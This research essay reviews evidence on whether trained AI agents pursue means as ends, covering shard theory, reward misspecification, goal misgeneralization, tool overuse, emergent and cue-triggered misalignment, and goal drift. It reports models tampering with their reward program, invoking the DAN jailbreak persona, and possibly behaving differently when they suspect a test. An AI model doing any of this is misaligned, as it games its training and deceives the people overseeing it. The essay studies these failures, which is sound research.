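Shard theory is compatible with both outcomes. A shard is an influence that certain situations activate, so it is somewhat like a habit, but it may influence a plan. Turner leaves open how and when shards grow from reflexes tied to a context into goals. He expects some of the larger shards, such as the pull towards going home, to carry over to new environments.

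Thane Ruthenis proposes an answer in *Value Formation*, which follows an imaginary agent through training. At first the agent has only simple rules. Each triggers an action when some part of the situation looks a certain way, and none includes a reason. The environment is too complicated for fixed rules alone, so training also develops a general ability to search for ways to reach any given outcome. The rules begin to direct this search. The agent then studies its own rules, works out which outcome each one tends to bring about, and starts to pursue that outcome deliberately in the situations where the rule used to apply. For example, a rule for looking in the files when a question contains an unfamiliar name could become the goal of knowing who people are.

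Ruthenis considers the objection that this goes too far, since it would count the rule for folding a blanket as a value when it is surely only a skill. He answers that blanket-folding is a rudimentary value, but too weak to influence the result much.

So far the account supports the argument that tendencies become goals, but its next stage complicates that argument. Ruthenis expects the agent to merge its contextual goals. If two of them together control some further outcome, the agent adopts that outcome and no longer cares about the original two. His example is a vain man who grew up liking expensive cars and silk pillows. Once he concludes that he had valued status all along, he will happily exchange them for yachts and champagne. An agent that merged its goals would likewise gather information only where doing so served the goal behind it.

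This works if the means all serve a single outcome. But information serves so many ends that an agent may find nothing they have in common except being able to get things done. Ngo's *Value systematization* describes how an agent that valued curiosity, access to more tools and stockpiling resources might come to see all of them as cases of "gaining power over the world". Merging these values would then replace several means with a more general one.

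Ngo also describes the opposite process, in which values become narrower. An agent that valued acquiring resources might be trained further in environments where money was the only resource. Valuing only money would earn just as much reward there, so the broader value could disappear. An agent may therefore lose a general tendency if its last stage of training is narrow.

The order of events matters too. Ruthenis imagines someone who enjoys pictures of spiders and facts about them and decides that he likes spiders, then moves to a country where real ones frighten him. If he had met them first, he might have reached a different view. Some people who accept shard theory doubt that an agent would merge all its values, because it would have to give up things it currently values. No experiment has yet followed an agent through these stages, so the essays are best read as descriptions of what could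 happen.

The possibilities give different results in the tests that separate habits from goals:

| What training leaves in the agent | On a new kind of task | When the usual route is blocked | When the means serves nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate rule for each context | Doesn't use the means | Gives up | Carries on in familiar contexts |
| A general response tendency | Uses the means | Gives up | Carries on |
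| Planning that stops at the means | Uses the means | Finds another route | Carries on |
| Planning through to the task | Uses the means if it helps | Finds another route | Stops |

The argument's prediction holds only when planning stops at the means. People who played Keramati and colleagues' game under time pressure planned in roughly this way, and an AI agent could quite possibly do so too, particularly on long tasks where the final result is many steps away. But broad training doesn't produce this kind of planning by itself, because the variety that detaches a tendency from its context also rewards planning further ahead.

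### How bad it could be to treat a means as an end

If an agent comes to pursue a means for its own sake, the harm can be as great as the environment allows, as Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show with a simple example in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. The harm is not necessarily limited to minor faults such as looking things up too often.

Their example has three states. In the common state, the agent gets no reward, and its attempts to leave succeed only occasionally. Leaving takes it to the instrumental state, where it loses 1 per step. It can stay there for any number of steps or move on to the terminal state, which gives a large reward and sends it back to the common state.

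Suppose the large reward is 20 and leaving the common state takes 15 steps on average. A full round then takes 17 steps and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 1.1 per step. An agent that stays in the instrumental state forever earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

Suppose the developers train the agent on a reward function that mistakenly gives x for each step in the instrumental state. Staying there then earns x per step, and going round earns (x + 20) / 17. Staying earns more when x is greater than 1.25, so a mistake that is small compared with the reward of 20 is enough to make the agent stay at the means and never reach the end.

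Marklund and colleagues are interested in a particular mistake, which is to mix a state's value, meaning the future reward it leads to, into its reward. If β is the share of value in the mixture,

mistaken reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value

With the numbers above, the agent stays in the instrumental state once β is greater than about 0.13. If the large reward is 1,000 and leaving the common state takes 1,000 steps, a β of about 0.002 is enough to keep it there. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however small β is, the agent will get the worst possible result if the final reward is large enough and the wait is long enough.

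They identify two features that make an environment sensitive to this mistake. The states with high reward are hard to revisit, and an agent can visit some states with low reward but high value as often as it likes. Many tasks for AI agents seem to have both, since an agent can usually finish a task only once but can look for more information indefinitely.

Marklund and colleagues study reward functions learned from human choices, not values that an agent acquires through broad training. In their example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, and her AI assistant has to work out why. If she enjoys vegetables, it should cook them more often. If she prefers ice cream and eats vegetables for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream. The usual methods assume that people judge only the reward in what they see, but people also consider where it will lead. Marklund and colleagues prove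 that if people choose between single steps in this way, the usual method learns the value of each state instead of its reward.

They give examples of how this could go wrong outside a three-state world. In an older experiment with the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key, an agent with a learned reward function stayed at the top of the ladder. A more worrying, hypothetical example involves therapists, who treat obsessive handwashing by asking patients to resist the urge for a minute, and then for longer and longer. An AI therapist that learned its reward from therapists' choices might value the short periods of resistance for themselves. It might then keep asking for them without ever building up to a cure, because a cured patient would no longer need treatment.

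If a means has only a stored value, an agent that plans further ahead can discover that it leads to no reward. But if the reward function itself rewards the means, planning further ahead only shows the agent how much more reward it could collect. Ngo and colleagues similarly point out that an agent with a biased reward model may pursue the wrong goal more effectively as its model of the world improves.

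During broad training, a reward that depends only on completing the task discourages an agent from gathering information endlessly, since it earns nothing until it finishes. An agent is more likely to treat a means as an end when developers also reward steps along the way, as they sometimes do to speed up learning. In one well-known case, an agent in a boat-racing game earned points for hitting targets along the course, and learned to circle through the same targets without finishing the race. A developer who rewarded a research agent for every source it consulted would risk teaching it to keep consulting sources without finishing its task.

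## What trained AI agents have been observed to do

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports an experiment in which GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, moved through small text mazes one square at a time, with the whole maze in view. In one maze, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the agent had to step on a key first. It succeeded in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key, which it no longer needed, in 17%. It made few wasteful moves, and 75% of those went towards the key.

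Another maze had two equally short routes, with a useless key on one of them. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, whereas an agent with no preference would do so in about half. It reached the goal slightly less often than in the same maze without a key (71.4% against 75.5%), but in about a hundred runs a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

The model was drawn to keys, but only weakly. An agent that wanted keys for themselves would probably have collected the useless one more than 17% of the time, since it had steps to spare. The attraction may have nothing to do with reward. The researchers suspect that the model learned to associate keys with progress in games from its training text. A model that has read about thousands of games in which the hero takes the key might head for one without storing any estimate of what keys are worth. The prompt also explained which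 symbol meant a key, which might have suggested that keys mattered.

Some of the moves may just have been mistakes. The researchers trained small classifiers to read, from the network's internal activity, where the agent took the walls, the goal and itself to be. In mazes without keys, 57.9% of the agent's wrong moves would have been right if the maze had looked as the classifiers reconstructed it. Giving the key a meaningless name would be one way to separate these explanations. If the pull toward the key then vanished, it came from the word. Reward contributed to the pull if it grew after the agent had earned reward in mazes with real doors.

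### Coins, cheese and surplus keys

Older experiments avoid the influence of text because their agents learned from scratch by playing simple video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used CoinRun, a game in which the player runs from left to right past enemies and obstacles. The agent was rewarded only for reaching the coin, which during training was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end.

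The agent still got the coin quite often, because the coin was often on its way. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, and an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The researchers thought the small difference might come from skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

The agent had trained on 100,000 varied levels generated by a program, but the coin was in the same relative place in every one. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels made the agent go for it much more often. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents that trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find coins anywhere. An agent trained to find cheese near the top right corner of a maze needed more variety, and it kept relying on the corner until the region where the cheese could appear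 was quite large.

CoinRun also shows that an agent can act without aiming for the states it values most, even though those values helped to train its behaviour. The network's estimate of future reward was highest when the agent stood next to the wall at the end of the level, and whether a coin was in sight made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall passable. If the agent had been steering towards whatever it valued most, it should have stopped at the wall or turned back. Instead, it ran straight through all 114 times it got there, so its behaviour amounted to "keep going right". A high stored value for a state therefore doesn't make that state a goal in an agent of this kind, which doesn't use the value to choose its actions.

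Whether "keep going right" was itself a goal is harder to answer. Langosco and colleagues propose comparing how probable the agent's path would be if it were pursuing some reward with how probable it would be if the agent were following a fixed rule with no particular end. In a small grid, they estimated a 99.99% probability that an agent was pursuing a reward when it started from a new square and travelled to where the goal used to be. For an agent that got stuck when it started from a new square, the estimate was 6.7%. The comparison measures only how well a goal predicts the path, so it would probably also count the default network of Moskovitz and colleagues as pursuing a reward, although that network headed for the most common destination without representing what was there.

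In another of their games, an agent kept collecting keys it didn't need. It walked through mazes where each key opened one chest, and it earned reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless. Sometimes it then spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of collected keys in the corner of the screen.

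This is the clearest case so far of an AI agent pursuing a means beyond its usefulness, and the agent found its way to the keys in mazes it had never seen. But it could have done this by responding to any key on the screen, without representing "having keys" as an outcome. The experiment also doesn't support the idea that variety caused the problem. The agent's training never included a surplus of keys, and nothing in it distinguished "collect keys" from "collect the keys you need".

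Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured what share of training levels had to reveal the difference between the intended goal and a similar one before an agent learned the intended goal. In one game, the usual levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the revealing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. With ordinary training, the agent kept collecting too many keys until about 10% of its training levels were revealing. In another game, where a mouse had to tell cheese from the dish the cheese usually sat on, 1% was enough.

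They also proved that a rare exception can fail to teach an agent anything. Suppose each level is scored from 0 to 1. An agent that pursues the wrong goal can lose at most 1 on each revealing level, so if 2% of levels are revealing, its average score is at most 0.02 below the best possible. Training that stops within 0.02 of the best score may therefore leave the wrong goal in place.

One remedy is to train an agent more on levels where it scores far below the best possible score. An agent with the wrong goal will do badly on levels where that goal and the intended one lead to different behavior. In a game with cheese usually in the corner, this worked when only 1% of the original levels were of this kind. It was less dependable in a game with keys and chests. One version of the method did worse than ordinary training when the program had to estimate the best possible score from the agent's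 own past results.

### Overused tools and rules that spread

Language models also learn to use tools by trial and error, and some learn to use them too much. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), researchers trained models on mathematics problems, rewarding only the final answer and allowing tool calls in up to 16 turns per problem. The models called tools more often as training went on, and the smallest model's use rose fastest. The researchers estimated the largest number of calls that a correct answer to each problem took, then averaged this over the problems. The trained models consistently made more calls than that average.

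*Learning When Not to Act* (2026) describes how models with the same kind of training may run a Python program or a web search to do elementary arithmetic. The researchers trained models to stop this by penalising tool calls on questions the models could have answered unaided. Unnecessary calls fell sharply and accuracy rose on nine sets of test questions.

Both results fit the update formula for an agent that checks its documents, under which a useless step becomes rarer only if it lowers the reward. The models may call tools without wanting to use them, either because they have a general tendency to call whatever tool is available or because they are unsure which sums they can do unaided, which would make a call a sensible precaution. Neither group of researchers took the tools away to see whether a model would look for another calculator.

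How widely a rewarded step spreads is the subject of an unusually well-controlled experiment by Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*. They trained small language models from scratch on 9 million simple puzzle games, so they knew exactly what the models had read. In the games, each obstacle has a usual tool, such as a key for a chest. The key works 80% of the time. Occasionally the lock has changed, and then the key never works and only another tool, such as a hammer, will do. A player who has seen the key fail k times should believe that the lock has changed with probability

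v / (v + (1 − v) × 0.2^k)

where v is how often locks change. If v is 5%, the probability is 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. Reaching for the hammer is the better bet once the probability passes about 44%, so the best player tries the key twice.

Before reward training, the models switched about as often as these beliefs would suggest. Reward training made them more decisive. For locks that changed 5% of the time, the share of cases in which they chose the hammer fell from 22% to 10% after one failure and rose from 56% to 77% after two. Here reward training didn't make the usual response more persistent, even though the key had earned most of the rewards.

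Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues first trained models on games in which players seldom switched to the hammer in time, then trained them by reward. When players had switched at the right moment in at most 1 in 232 decisions, the models didn't learn to switch in any of 90 reward-training runs, and the training cut their already small chance of trying the hammer by between a quarter and a half. Training by reward can't strengthen a choice that never appears among the successful attempts.

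In the runs with rare switching, models mostly learned to switch for all nine tested obstacles or for none. Of 210 runs, 53 learned all nine rules, 138 learned none and 19 fell in between. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the obstacles during training, yet its tendency to switch there rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned something like "after the usual tool fails, try the other one" and applied it to an obstacle where switching had never been rewarded.

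This is good evidence that reward can strengthen a tendency that extends to untrained cases. But reward may not have made the tendency general. In the games the models had read, each player who switched early did so at every obstacle, so the models could already have learned early switching as a single trait. All nine obstacles also appeared in the same kind of puzzle with the same wording, and nobody tested whether the tendency would carry over to a different kind of task.

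Research on cheating provides some evidence of wider transfer. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, describe a study by Denison and colleagues, who trained language models on a series of tasks where the models could earn the reward without doing the task. The models then rewrote a mock-up of the program that calculated their reward, rarely but often enough to measure. Schulz and Scheuber point out that reward can also strengthen a character the model learned from its training text. In another study, a model that earned reward for giving bad advice began to mention DAN more often in its reasoning. DAN is a persona that internet users invented to get chatbots to break their rules. A model that takes on the character of a cheat might cheat in every situation without valuing anything it gains by cheating.

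### Behaviour that waits for its cue

Training a model on a narrow behaviour can change how it behaves in unrelated situations. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure computer code without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about matters of fact and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. This result, known as emergent misalignment, looks like the opposite of a habit, since the tendency appeared in many contexts after training in one.

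The spread is uneven, though. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal response to a question before the narrow training could help predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards. So where the behaviour appeared depended partly on what the model had already learned from text.

Later work found that the behaviour can also depend on a cue. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained models on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, at most 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to standard questions and 2.1% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned. When the researchers added an instruction to format the answer as Python code, as in the training examples, the rates were 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1, with only 20% insecure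 code in the mixture.

The cue can be a topic. In another experiment, the researchers gave GPT-4o cooking recipes in which only the fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, the model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was on a road trip.

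Retraining a model on good behaviour can leave the same gap. Models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful conversation passed the standard test questions but still misbehaved when the prompt resembled code. Dubiński and colleagues cite a precedent at the AI company Anthropic, reported by MacDiarmid and colleagues in November 2025. A model had learned to cheat in the company's real training tasks, and further training on human feedback corrected its behaviour in chat but not in agentic tasks. This resembles the result in Bouton's rats, whose extinguished responses returned in another chamber.

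Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that good examples can even tie a behaviour to its cue. They told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the same model had written for other users without the German instruction. The copy trained on this mixture answered Michael's ordinary questions in German 72% of the time, and everyone else's in English.

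A more worrying version used examples of cheating on simple tasks, each with an instruction that the only aim was to satisfy the grading program. Developers add such instructions hoping the model will connect the cheating with the instruction and behave well without it. After training on these examples alone, 6.7% of the model's answers under that instruction were misaligned, against 4.3% for the untrained model. When 80% of the examples were instead honest answers under an ordinary instruction, the rate rose to 15.7% under the grading instruction but stayed at 4.5% under the ordinary one.

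Clarke and colleagues explain this in nearly the same way as the traveller who sometimes sits in a café without buying a paper. In the first case, the format of the task is the café and the name Michael is the paper. As long as the two always occur together, a model can attach the German to either. Examples with the format but without the name or the German show that the format isn't responsible, so the credit moves to the name. The researchers themselves draw the comparison with Rescorla and Wagner's rule. Their model predicts that the trained copy will show this share of the trait when it sees the name in ordinary chat:

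share = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + q × N))

Here P is the number of poisoned examples, meaning those that carry the hidden trait, and N is the number of clean ones. The value of q runs from 0, if the clean examples are unrelated to the poisoned ones, to 1, if they are of exactly the same kind. The constants a and c express how strongly training resists attaching the trait to the format and to the name. The format is the more prominent feature, so a is much smaller. Clarke and colleagues use a = 50 and c = 1,500 as an illustration, and with q = 1 these give the following:

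| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Share predicted by the formula | German replies to Michael |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 0.03 | 0% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0.76 | 72% |
| 30,000 | 0 | 0.03 | 0% |
| 9,000 | 21,000 | 0.81 | 59% |

The formula matches the overall pattern, but its constants are only illustrative, so the near match in the second row means little. It also can't explain why one of the two models tested learned the trait from 50,000 poisoned examples without any clean ones. The German disappeared when general instructions replaced the clean lists, as the formula predicts for q = 0.

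In the café calculation, the paper and the setting received equal credit until experience separated them. With the formula, the setting received nearly all the credit from the start because it was the larger feature. A means may therefore gain little general value from training if a more conspicuous feature is always present and receives most of the credit.

The result also complicates the remedy of including tasks where a means is useless. Such tasks teach an agent to distinguish two kinds of task, but not necessarily by the right feature. If every task where searching wasted time used one file format, the agent could learn to search unless it saw that format. However, Clarke and colleagues trained models of modest size to imitate examples and did not reward them for results. When they replaced the usual training algorithm with a simpler one, the German never appeared. It is unknown whether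 contrast works as strongly in reward training on long tasks.

### Temporary goals in a trading game

Some researchers give an agent a temporary goal that serves a larger one, then check whether it stops pursuing the temporary one. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had language models manage an imaginary investment fund. The models had standing instructions to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in, but first to maximise profit until the fund reached a certain size. The researchers were looking for early signs of what they call intrinsification, in which an AI system adopts an instrumental goal as a permanent one.

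All of the models except Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted substantially from the original goal, and they drifted further after pursuing profit for longer. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 rounds. The models often kept polluting stocks they had been instructed to sell, and this was a more common failure than buying the wrong ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku hardly ever bought the wrong stocks in the version without outside pressure, but it left more and more of its old ones unsold.

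An agent that had come to want profit should have kept buying profitable stocks, so a failure to sell looks more like inertia. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with a long filler message, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the instructions was not the main cause. When they replaced the models' own replies during that phase with nonsense sentences, the models drifted more as the nonsense got longer. The models were apparently copying the pattern of their earlier replies, whatever it was. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and the researchers call it only suggestive.

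*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and swapped the two aims, so that cutting emissions was now the temporary one. Most models detected when the temporary phase had ended, and most then drifted little. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified the goal correctly but didn't fully act on it.

Menon and colleagues also had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Many continued its mistakes, typically putting new money into the right stocks but leaving the old ones alone. After the longest temporary phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten rounds. In another test, the researchers reversed the aim in the standing instructions halfway through. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, while Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept to the old aim. The version of Claude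 that reasons at length before acting usually switched.

These failures resemble habits in one respect, because a record of repeated actions made the same action more likely. They are weak evidence about what reward training leaves behind, because the aims came from instructions and the tendency came from the record of the conversation in the agent's context. Schulz and Scheuber distinguish such states, which disappear when a new conversation starts, from lasting ones that training has written into the network. A means that had become a goal through training would be a lasting state.

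### A devaluation test for a trained agent

Nobody appears to have published the most directly relevant experiment, which would use reward to train a language-model agent to use a means, make the means worthless, and see whether the agent kept pursuing it. Schulz and Scheuber propose a similar experiment to study compulsive behaviour. In their design, two identical copies of an agent earn reward for particular responses to particular cues, one training briefly and the other for a long time. The experimenter then makes the outcome worthless, either by telling the agent that it is or by setting the outcome's reward to zero in a separate phase without saying so, and tests the agent without feedback.

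Experiments on habits in language models need a control that experiments on rats don't, because the text used to train the models includes descriptions of habits. Schulz and Scheuber suggest a "told copy", which is the same model without the training being studied but with a description of that training in its prompt. If the told copy behaves like the trained model, the result may only reflect the model's prediction of how such an agent would behave. They examined 43 studies that apply psychiatric terms to machines or induce comparable states in them, and found that none of the studies on models trained on text had tested for this possibility.

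Their design can be extended to test whether training on varied tasks turns a means, such as searching an archive for records, into a goal. One copy of a model would earn reward on a single family of tasks, such as handling customer complaints, where the answer depends on a record in the archive. A second copy would train on ten families, such as medical billing, travel booking and software repair, with the same total number of successful searches. A third would train on the same ten families with the right record already in its prompt, so searching never earned reward. A fourth would train on ten families that included some tasks where searching only wasted time. The results with surplus keys suggest making these time-wasting tasks at least a tenth of the total, and the results of Clarke and colleagues suggest varying everything else about them.

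The experimenter would then make the records worthless while the agent had no access to the search tool, just as the rats had no access to the lever. The agent would receive records directly and find that they were no longer relevant to the answers. The final test would use a new family of tasks, with no scores. The usual search tool would work in half of the tasks. In the other half it would fail, but the agent could still get the records by a slower route, such as asking another program for them.

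| New family of tasks | Search tool works | Search tool fails, slower route available |
|---|---|---|
| Records matter | Whether the agent still knows how to search | Whether it can find the slower route |
| Records are worthless | Whether a tendency to search persists | Whether it goes after the records themselves |

The bottom-right cell matters most. If the second copy took the slower route to worthless records more often than the first and third, variety would have helped turn the records from a means into something the agent sought for their own sake. If a copy searched only when the usual tool worked, that would point to a general response tendency. If it didn't search at all, that would show the records had only ever been a means. Testing the fourth copy would show whether a few tasks of the opposite kind are enough to prevent the problem.

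An agent may also seek worthless records because it doubts that they are worthless. In experiments by Molinero and colleagues, people who kept pressing a key tended to believe that it still earned a reward. The experimenter could ask separate copies of the agent whether the records are worthless and compare their answers with what the agents do.

The experiment would need many training runs for each condition, however many tasks each agent then attempted. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that two runs with identical settings could end with opposite results. If each run had an even chance of learning a general tendency, single agents from two identical conditions would differ half the time, and an experimenter could easily attribute the difference to variety.

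The slower route is also informative only if the agent can plan, and the evidence on that is mixed. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) studied transformers, the type of network behind language models, that learned to find rewards in new mazes from a record of earlier exploration. When the researchers hid information about the squares between the network and the reward, they found no sign that it relied on planning a path. The researchers who ran the key experiment, however, could predict some of GPT-OSS-20B's upcoming moves from its internal activity. Their best classifier got the next five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. But changing that activity in any single layer had no reliable effect on the agent's moves, so it may not have been using the plan that the classifier found. The top row of the table would show whether an agent can find the slower route when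 it has good reason to.

Finally, an agent may work out that it is in an experiment. Schulz and Scheuber recall the psychologist Martin Orne's finding that people who guess what an experimenter expects can produce it. An archive of pointless records and a search tool that suddenly fails would be strong hints. If an agent's context is its whole input, these hints are as much a part of that context as the name Michael or the request for Python code, and Dubiński and colleagues have shown how different a model can look when such a cue is present. The experimenter could hide the worthless records among ordinary work, run the test in several disguises, and compare attempts in which the agent remarks on being tested with those in which it doesn't. If the agent went after the records only in the disguised versions, the obvious versions would have measured how it behaves when it thinks it is being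 watched.
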